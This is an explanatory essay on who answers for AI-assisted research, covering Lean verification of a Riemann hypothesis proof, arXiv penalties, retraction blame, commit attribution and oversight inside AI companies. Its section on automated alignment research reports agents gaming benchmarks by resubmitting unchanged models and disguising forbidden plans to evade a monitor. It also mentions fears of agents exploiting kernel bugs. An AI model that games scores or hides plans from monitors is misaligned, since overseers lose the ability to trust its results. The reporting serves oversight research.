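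Automatic reference checks take reviewers almost no time, so journals have little reason to skip them, and the organisers of Agents4Science did run them. But readers may mistake a pass for evidence about the research itself. These checks are the easiest to pass, and someone still has to examine the paper's code and methods.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formal verification can check a whole mathematical argument, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

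The most demanding use so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no human-readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is more than any referee could have read.

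A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts vet what goes into it. The certification covered four points:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
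- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people accepted the exported proof.

Using several checkers guards against a faulty kernel, because a false proof that relied on a bug in one checker would probably fail in another. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel during 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. Breitner also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result.

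Mathematicians outside Anthropic reran the checks on their own machines. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel and an independent one without errors. Sutherland (2026) published similar results from MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 25 November, Anthropic researchers and Claude posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked that too, and six kernels accepted it.

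Both mathematicians used Claude Code to run their checks. The kernels accepted the proof, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the work. Readers therefore don't have to rely on Claude's claims to have verified things, which Schwartz found could be wrong.

The checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why, so mathematicians who want to understand the ideas will have to do that work separately. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with help from three AI systems. The 22 November version has 265 pages and reduces the proof to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. A human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release, and Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

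### Reading the statement

All these checks would be of little use if the formal statement did not mean what mathematicians think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although it looks right and compiles.

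That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone had written the Riemann hypothesis so that it covered only zeros with real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be true and fairly easy to prove. Every kernel would accept the proof, even though the actual hypothesis would remain unproved.

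OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked its main result. The code is still useful for what it covers, and three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

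Checking a theorem's statement can be hard work. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena knew of no one who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the theorem could be proved from them, which rules out many mistakes but not all.

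The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case, because its statement is short and was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed. Alpöge's release also proves a generalised version, about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Those statements did not come from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, a "greater than" sign excludes genuine zeros whose real part is 0, and "greater than or equal to" would make the statements false. Rubinstein therefore published the theorems exactly as they appear in Lean, with an explanation of why they express the hypotheses mathematicians had in mind, so that others can check his reading as well as the proof.

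## Who answers when AI-assisted research is wrong?

Under the instrument view, the human authors are responsible for any error that gets past all these checks, whether or not they made it themselves. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced a penalty based on this principle: a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have plainly not checked.

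### arXiv's one-year suspension

The announcement, which the statistics blog FlowingData reprinted, starts from arXiv's existing rule that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The ban applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model produced. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and the model's comments to the author, such as an offer to change a summary or a note that the numbers in a table are illustrative and the author should fill in the real ones.

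According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses a detection algorithm to look for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. The Next Web reported that a section chair must confirm each ban and that authors can appeal.

It is less clear what happens after the year ends. Dietterich wrote that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference would then have to accept an author's work before arXiv would post it, and gave no end date. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations*, quotes the AI researcher Luca Ambrogioni, who called a permanent response to one careless mistake absurd. But in July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that arXiv imposes this requirement only in some cases and typically drops it after three papers. The librarian Aaron Tay pointed out that Dietterich had set out the policy on X, not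 on a formal page of arXiv's website.

Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv had punished breaches of its code before, but had only recently standardised the penalties for misusing AI, which he wanted to publicise as a deterrent. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that this will work at arXiv's scale. He notes in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that thousands of papers with hallucinated references are likely to appear on arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge every case and respond to appeals, and if they punished only a few authors, the rest would have little to fear.

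If arXiv were to suspend authors for one in 50 offending papers, someone who submitted two such papers a month, the most arXiv now allows, could expect to avoid suspension for about two years. The monthly limit has not reduced the moderators' workload either. arXiv received just over 30,000 papers in March 2026 and 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

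### Whether every author can check everything

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked Dietterich whether arXiv really expected every author to check every citation, even one in a language the author cannot read or on technical material that only a co-author understands. Miller later said in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) that errors can creep in because economics papers pass back and forth between many authors. He compared a hallucinated reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit, which he said deserves a ticket, not "the death penalty".

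The political scientist Scott Gehlbach replied to such complaints in a blog post. To him, putting your name on a paper has always meant that you verified every claim, number and proof in it. Co-authors should run the code a graduate student wrote, walk through a colleague's proof and ask questions, and read the papers someone else cited. People who already work this way only have to treat a language model as they treat their human colleagues. Gehlbach suggests that those who find arXiv's policy unreasonable might ask themselves what their names on earlier papers meant.

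Many authors have never met this standard. As Hardwig observed, they often lack the time and expertise to check their colleagues' work, and ICMJE does not require them to redo it. But Miller's objection is weaker against the ban than against the principle behind it. An author who cannot read a Japanese article can still check that it exists. Any co-author could find every mistake Dietterich listed by reading the manuscript and searching for the references. The wrong formula in Schwartz's draft, which took a specialist hours to find, would not count as the incontrovertible evidence the ban requires.

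arXiv also makes exceptions. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that it would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration had posted a bad paper. It would leave the collaboration to identify and punish that person, whom arXiv might suspend as well. Nor does it hold people responsible for papers that someone else put their names on without asking. arXiv therefore accepts something like Miller's objection for a team of thousands, but typically not for a team of five.

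Joint responsibility is riskiest for people who sign many papers. If each paper has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a false reference that a co-author pasted in, someone who signs 20 papers a year has a roughly 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of signing at least one such paper. The head of a large laboratory may not have touched the reference list, but can require everyone to run a reference checker. arXiv's rule makes that person liable, which is one of the better arguments for it.

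### Nineteen education papers

Journals have less power over authors than arXiv does. In May 2026 the British Educational Research Association (BERA) removed 19 papers with suspected AI-generated references. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher who has exposed suspect references in several education journals, urged BERA to retract more. He told Grove that AI had done much of the thinking in such papers, rather than just polishing the English.

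BERA uses the publisher Wiley's system, which screens submissions for referencing errors and alerts editors. The 19 papers either got past the system and the editors or came out before Wiley introduced it. Their authors lost the publications, and Grove mentions no further penalty for them. Grove also mentions no penalty for the editors and reviewers who let the papers through, or for the developers of whatever AI the authors used.

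Tay describes a book on machine learning that Springer Nature retracted because the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references and no longer had confidence in the rest of the text. By contrast, two American lawyers who repeatedly cited non-existent cases lost the right to practise in a major appeals court for six months. Courts can punish the people who sign a document, whereas journals can correct or withdraw it, but any further punishment usually depends on an employer or funder.

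David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, thinks universities should investigate, because they have records that journals don't. India's main research funder will soon make applicants declare any retractions from the previous five years. Sholto David, who looks for manipulated images in scientific papers, worries that such penalties could be unfair, "especially to students", and could discourage universities from retracting their own bad research.

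### Which authors pay for a retraction

A retraction notice names all the authors, but they do not suffer equally. Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for famous scientists getting more than their share of the credit for joint work. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) examined who gets the blame, using 276 retractions of papers by teams whose members had not reported the error themselves.

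The researchers counted citations to the 732 authors' earlier papers. Those papers had not changed, so a drop in citations would suggest that readers thought less of the author. They compared each paper with two others from the same field and year that had attracted citations at nearly the same rate until the retraction. Citations to the earlier papers fell by 4.8 per cent in the first two years after the retraction, and by 13 per cent after five years or more. Authors in the top tenth by h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has, lost few citations or none. Less established authors lost the most when they had an eminent co-author.

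Jin and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which describes how people should revise their beliefs given new evidence. Readers know that the paper was wrong but not whose part, so they rely on what they already thought of each author. Suppose a careful author's part is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a careless author's part is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and one wrong part invalidates the paper. Suppose also that readers are 99 per cent sure that a famous author is careful, but only 60 per cent sure that an unknown one is.

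When an unknown author has a famous co-author, the chance of a bad paper is about 2.1 per cent if the unknown author is careful and about 11 per cent if the unknown author is careless. After a retraction, the probability that the unknown author is careful is therefore (0.6 × 0.021) ÷ (0.6 × 0.021 + 0.4 × 0.11), or about 22 per cent. The table gives the results for different pairs.

| Author | Co-author | Readers' confidence before | After the retraction |
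|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Unknown | 99% | 97% |
| Unknown | Unknown | 60% | 37% |
| Unknown | Famous | 60% | 22% |

When a paper is wrong, readers blame an unknown author more if a coauthor is famous, because they have almost ruled out the famous coauthor as the source of the mistake. They do this regardless of who actually made it.

An author's eminence seems to matter little when readers can tell who was at fault. Jin and colleagues also studied people who had several papers retracted, each with different co-authors, which suggested that the shared author was to blame. Citations to that author's work fell sharply, while citations to the innocent co-authors' work rose, and eminence made no significant difference in either group. A statement of who ran the AI model and who checked its output might therefore protect junior authors who did neither. Owning up also seems to help, since earlier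 research that Jin and colleagues cite found no loss of citations when authors had reported the error themselves.

They also found that ordinary authors lost far fewer citations after a retraction when their co-authors were newcomers with no earlier publications, presumably because readers blamed the newcomers. Readers might similarly blame a named AI model, and blame the human authors too little. But the retractions date from 1993 to 2009, and all the teams were human.

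Some authors stop publishing around the time one of their papers is retracted. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) followed authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9 per cent had stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Authors whose first paper came out no more than three years before the retraction were much more likely to leave. Many young researchers leave anyway, so Memon and colleagues also matched 2,743 authors with others who had similar careers but no retraction. The authors with a retraction still left earlier, and the gap was wider when the retraction got more attention online. Some of them may have committed the misconduct that led to the retraction, so the loss of their careers was not necessarily unfair.

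Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career authors. If arXiv enforces its ban evenly, it will probably suspend many early-career researchers. They may well have pasted in the references themselves, but a year without preprints is likely to harm their careers more than it would harm a tenured professor's.

### Misconduct findings against staff and students

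Formal penalties for misconduct already reach people who may never have been named on a paper. In *Males are overrepresented among life science researchers committing scientific misconduct*, Fang, Bennett and Casadevall (2013) used the annual reports of the US Office of Research Integrity to identify 228 people who had committed misconduct, which involved fraud in 94 per cent of cases. Students and postdoctoral researchers accounted for 40 per cent of the cases and faculty members for 32 per cent, according to Live Science's *Men Commit More Scientific Fraud Than Women*. The other 28 per cent involved technicians, study coordinators and other laboratory staff.

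68 per cent of the culprits were trainees or staff. This does not mean that junior people cheat more, because the figures do not account for how many people work at each level. Casadevall had expected most of the culprits to be trainees and was surprised that so many were well established. *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* argues that such statistics are most useful as evidence of how well institutions detect misconduct. Professors may find it easier to report technicians than the reverse, which would raise the junior share.

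These were also findings of misconduct, not honest error. A technician who fabricates data does so deliberately. If a student trusts a faulty AI analysis, the US rule would not treat the mistake as misconduct unless the student had been reckless. The student could still lose a paper or their reputation, or be barred from arXiv for a year.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human who had little control over a system takes the blame when it fails. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

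The comparison does not fit an author who asked a chatbot for references and pasted them in. The author could have looked them up in minutes, and nobody else was better placed to do so. It fits better when a supervisor tells a student to run an AI scientist system overnight and put both their names on the result. It may also fit an author who relies on an opaque classifier. Koskinen doubts that anyone can take full responsibility for such a classifier, though Peters disagrees.

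The operator of a failing machine may have only seconds to react, but authors can usually delay a submission until they have checked it, or decide not to submit it. It is therefore reasonable to blame a professor who published an analysis nobody in the laboratory could check. It is less reasonable to blame a student co-author equally, because the student may not have been free to refuse.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that using AI reduces the credit people deserve for good work but not the blame they deserve for bad work. John Danaher, a co-author, quotes the reasoning in a 2023 piece of the same title on Philosophical Disquisitions. People can deserve blame for harm they did not intend if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit only if they put in effort or show some talent. Someone who publishes a model's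 response to a one-line prompt without checking it therefore deserves little credit if the argument is elegant, but can still be blamed for negligence if it is false.

Later experiments with participants in Britain, China and elsewhere partly supported this. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text written with a personalised model than for one written with a standard model. The kind of model mostly did not affect how much they blamed users for a harmful text. British participants also blamed people more if they had used any model than if they had used none.

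The asymmetry gives authors another reason to hide AI use, since an author who doesn't disclose it can get full credit for good results. But checking also takes effort and skill. Schwartz spent much of two weeks finding Claude's mistakes, and by Porsdam Mann and colleagues' own reasoning he earned credit for that. The asymmetry is greatest for people who check least, and they have little reason to complain about it.

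### A video of an author explaining the work

Editors could also check before publication whether anyone can answer for a paper. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that partly do this. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission therefore needs a video of an author explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public, with authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

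The cap forces someone with 20 AI-written papers to choose the best five. Publishing the names lets colleagues see a bad submission even if the committee rejects it, so authors risk their reputations by submitting one. But the cap doesn't limit how many people submit, and the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, against about 800 at the previous two conferences.

A video could expose an author who does not know the main idea or why the proof needs one of its assumptions. It is a weaker test than an oral examination because nobody can interrupt with a question, and the author can rehearse a script, even one written by a model. The video also does not test co-authors who do not appear in it, so STOC asks for much less than Gehlbach does. Reviewers could make the test harder by choosing one step after reading the paper and asking an author to explain it live.

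Even an author who understands a paper can be wrong about it. Schwartz could have given a fluent talk about his draft before he noticed that its central formula was wrong. A proof can also be correct before people understand it. Computers confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before mathematicians had a readable account of it. A good video is useful evidence that someone could respond if a reader finds a problem, but the committee still needs someone to check the proof.

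### What the developer answers for

Under the research rules described so far, an AI developer is not responsible for anything its model contributes to someone else's paper. COPE, arXiv and the US misconduct rule all hold people responsible. A developer's employees, such as Alpöge, are responsible for papers they sign, but only as authors. If the developer discovers a fault in the model, neither COPE nor ICMJE requires it to warn the researchers who used the faulty version.

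Two of Porsdam Mann's co-authors, Nikolaj Møller and Peter Treit, quoted by the University of Oxford (2023), suggested that developers follow the example of self-regulation in biomedicine and be open about their practices. Another co-author, Julian Koplin, said users should be accountable for the accuracy of any AI-generated text they use.

Developers can prevent hallucinated references with less effort than anyone else. Tay explains that specialised search tools such as Consensus and Undermind first retrieve real papers and then have a model write an answer that cites them. Ordinary code can check that each citation matches a retrieved paper, and make the model try again if it doesn't. When Tay tested 100 references from the two tools, a checker flagged seven, but all seven were real works with errors in details such as the title or year. The test was small and informal, but it suggests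 that a developer can use one piece of software to remove a fault that thousands of authors would otherwise have to look for separately.

Miller expects hallucinated references to disappear within a few years or even months. arXiv would then lose its clearest evidence that authors had not checked a model's work. The model could still cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not make, and Tay leaves it to the researcher to catch that error.

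## Oversight of AI research inside companies, where there is often no byline

arXiv can suspend only people who submit papers to it, and journals can correct only what they have published. Much of the research that AI does at the leading AI companies may never reach either. An agent might rewrite part of a training program overnight, run the experiment that decides which data go into the next model, and write up the results for the team. If nobody submits that work anywhere, the disclosure rules of COPE and ICMJE don't apply to it. Nor does the US misconduct rule, which covers only research with Public Health Service funding.

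The work still affects people outside the company. If an AI agent makes a mistake in a safety test, the company could release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Companies choose which research to publish. For the rest, outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own figures to find out how much of the work AI did and who checked it.

### What the companies' figures count

In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Its best-known figure is that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The share was below 1 per cent in February, according to 吕 (*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, 2026).

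Anthropic used a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 a person and the AI collaborate. At AL4 the person sets a broad goal, the AI does most of the work from start to finish, and the person supervises, checks and makes the final decision. In August more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, 26 per cent was at AL4, and none was at AL5.

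In one example of AL4 work, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer hands Claude the report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. If the engineer noticed halfway through that Claude was looking in the wrong place and redirected it, one rater might still choose AL4 and another AL3. Anthropic accepts that this boundary is partly subjective, and that comparing companies would require a common method and outside verification.

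The other figures mostly count code:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of Anthropic's code comes from Claude (mid-2026) | New code in the production codebase | How difficult or important the code was |
| Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2024 (second quarter of 2026) | Volume of code per engineer | Whether the code is as good or as concise |
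| AI generates 50% of Google's new code | Share of new code | How much of it people rewrote or checked |

The Decoder reported both of Anthropic's code figures and noted that the real productivity gain is unclear. Google's figure comes from its parent company, Alphabet, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence of how widely programmers have adopted AI.

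The share of code written by AI also depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* discusses whether to include scripts and commands that someone runs once and throws away. Suppose an engineer and an AI model each write 100 lines of a finished program, and the model also writes 800 lines of throwaway scripts. The model's share is 50 per cent of the finished program but 90 per cent of all the code.

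Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code means for research. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. Others at METR disagree. Kwa also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did, which is more detail about checking than most journal disclosures include.

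Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that METR's earlier research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. 吕 reports that in early September OpenAI said it had built an automated AI research "intern" and that it aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. The intern's weakest point is still deciding what to work on, and people often have to step in on tasks of more than four hours.

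### Attribution in a software commit

Programmers already have a way to record who did what. Git, the most common software for tracking changes to code, stores each change as a commit, with its author's name, the date and a message. Suppose Priya Nair, an engineer at an AI company, uses a model to repair a test that gave models credit for questions they had skipped. The commit might look like this:

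```
commit 7be41d0
Author: Priya Nair <priya@lab.example>

    Stop counting skipped questions as correct

    Assisted-by: LLM
    Signed-off-by: Priya Nair <priya@lab.example>
    Reviewed-by: Tom Weiss <tom@lab.example>
```

The code on the first line is a hash of the change, the message and the commits before it. Git can show which commit last changed any line of a program, so a colleague who finds a fault in the test two years later can trace it to this commit, see that a model helped, and ask Nair or Weiss about it.

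Some teams name the model in commit messages with "Co-authored-by" instead of "Assisted-by". Programmers already use "Co-authored-by" to share credit with each other, so it presents the model as a contributor, while "Assisted-by" presents it as a tool. The two lines are equally easy to trace, but a developer can delete either one before committing, and then the record names only people.

The Linux project, whose operating system runs most of the world's servers, has a formal rule on AI-assisted code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule grew out of a 2025 meeting where Linux maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch (a proposed change), that patches written purely by machines were unwelcome, and that developers should disclose the tools they used. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the agreement,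 promised to write it down but not to enforce it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line. A developer uses that line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence, and only a human can legally certify this. The developer must also review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. This policy treats AI as an instrument, but contributions should also include an "Assisted-by" line to mark the AI's part.

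That line originally had to give the agent's name and the model's version. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that naming models "provides free advertising to proprietary software companies" and adds little useful information. In an earlier draft, Brauner explained that reviewers would still know from the shorter line to take particular care. A rival proposal, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, would have deleted the requirement.

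Brauner's patch lists its author, three reviewers and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and signed off on the patch. Journals, by contrast, seldom name their referees. But maintainers can no longer use the shorter line to find and recall the patches that a particular model version helped with.

It is unclear whether a line disclosing AI use makes reviewers more careful, just as it is unclear for disclosures in journals. A project could test this by hiding the line on a random half of AI-assisted patches and comparing how many faults reviewers found in each half. As AI use spreads, the line will also become less useful for distinguishing patches, as a disclosure does when nearly every paper carries it. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. At Anthropic,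 where Claude writes most of the code, reviewers would learn more from the model version, how independently the model worked and whether a person had read the result.

Anthropic does identify its agents. 吕 reports that about 30,000 of them work on research and engineering at any time, assigning tasks to one another and correcting one another's mistakes. Each keeps its identity when Anthropic upgrades the model it runs on, so staff can follow one agent's work over time. But they need a separate record of the model version, as with an AICID number that stays the same across releases.

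### Alignment research by Claude

Some research by AI inside companies does reach publication, with people on the byline. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, inventing claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, the work went as follows:

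1. Four agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each chose a training method and described it in a "mini-paper", with an abstract, related work and at least five references.
3. One AI monitor read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. Another rejected any method whose code did not match its mini-paper.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.
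5. The agents posted their results to a shared forum, read one another's and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The system froze each mini-paper before the agent saw any results, so the agent could not later invent a better reason for its method. The agents also never saw one of the benchmarks. On that benchmark, the method that led their own leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

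For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the highest of about 150 scores, so chance probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, let agents search for methods and then refine the best ones.

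They also tried the approach on one of Anthropic's own products. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. If a company used such a method in practice, an AI model would have shaped its successor's behaviour, and a record of which model did so would matter to anyone investigating a fault the two shared.

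People designed the benchmarks and the rules, but AI did most of the case-by-case checking. A monitor searched the logs of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reread every log the monitor flagged. They found cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, a version of reporting only the best test result. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to evade the monitor. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a method reported in the paper.

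The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Because the monitor that approved the code ran on the same model as the agents, it could have missed whatever they missed. Chen and colleagues also caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The three names on the byline and the ten in the acknowledgements all belong to humans. Claude appears in the description of the method, as the model behind the agents. King would probably want to credit it, since the agents thought of the winning methods. But the paper helps readers scrutinise the work much more than a byline credit would, because it identifies the model, explains how the agents worked, reports how often they cheated, and links to the code.

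### Using AI to judge research proposals

AI monitors are attractive because agents produce so much. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, having a person spend an hour reading each of the 1,601 mini-papers would cost about $240,000. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run. Anthropic also has automated checks on its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a retrospective test in which one such check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot.

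Chen and colleagues' monitors had to answer fairly definite questions, such as whether a program used test data. Judging whether a proposal is worth pursuing is harder. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 tests out of 20, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

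Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The test is small and covers one kind of judgement, and the human estimate shows that experts often disagree too. Models of the same generation can prove famous theorems, but a computer can check those proofs. A company that let a model choose which safety projects to fund would have much less reason to trust the model's choices than its proofs, and should at least record which choices the model made.

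### Safety thresholds for automated research

Several AI companies have promised to take extra precautions when AI can do a certain amount of their research. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical" it also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For AI that improves itself, one sign of the Critical level is that a model causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

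A company could measure the speed of progress without knowing who wrote the code. But progress might accelerate because the company hired more people or bought more computers, so to decide whether a model was the cause, it needs some record of what the model contributed. Other thresholds depend less on attribution, because a company can give a model research tasks and see whether it completes them. Chan and colleagues warn that such tests may not reflect how much AI automates in practice.

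Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research and its effects. Some, such as the number of researchers or spending on computers, don't require labelling AI-generated outputs. Another is the proportion of AI-generated outputs that turn out to be faulty, broken down by how closely people oversaw them. A company would have to build a system to label and track those outputs, which Chan and colleagues think would take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies.

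The next table shows what the labels would add. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its code in a month and later finds faults in 400 of them.

| Who wrote and reviewed the change | Changes | Faulty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it, another person reviewed it | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| AI wrote it, a person reviewed it | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| AI wrote it, only AI reviewed it | 3,000 | 240 | 8% |
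| All changes | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

Without labels, the company knows only the overall rate of 4 per cent. If it labelled AI's code but not the reviews, it would see 4.25 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for people, and might conclude that AI writes slightly worse code. The full table points to the changes that no person reviewed. But the company would still have to check whether staff had left the harder changes to AI reviewers, which could also explain the 8 per cent.

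Current company rules focus more on what models do than on which results they produced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. As 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI monitors all internal work in which models use tools. Staff who use its coding agent, Codex, must generally turn on Auto-Review, which returns potentially dangerous actions to the user. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident.

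Chan and colleagues point out that companies can monitor AI agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff. This monitoring creates detailed logs, which auditors can use to find faults that are not visible in a finished report. But an agent that uses the wrong formula in an analysis does nothing dangerous, so a monitor that looks for dangerous actions is not designed to catch it. People also see very little of the output. 吕 reports that automatic checks at Anthropic flag about 100,000 conversations a week, and about 50 reach a human reviewer after further filtering.

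In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that companies training their strongest models should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. Those documents would be easier to assess if they stated which evidence came from AI and whether any model that ran a test was testing itself or a closely related model, much as journals ask authors about conflicts of interest.

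Outside assessors can stand in for the readers that internal research lacks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose assessors must disclose conflicts of interest. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk teams have.

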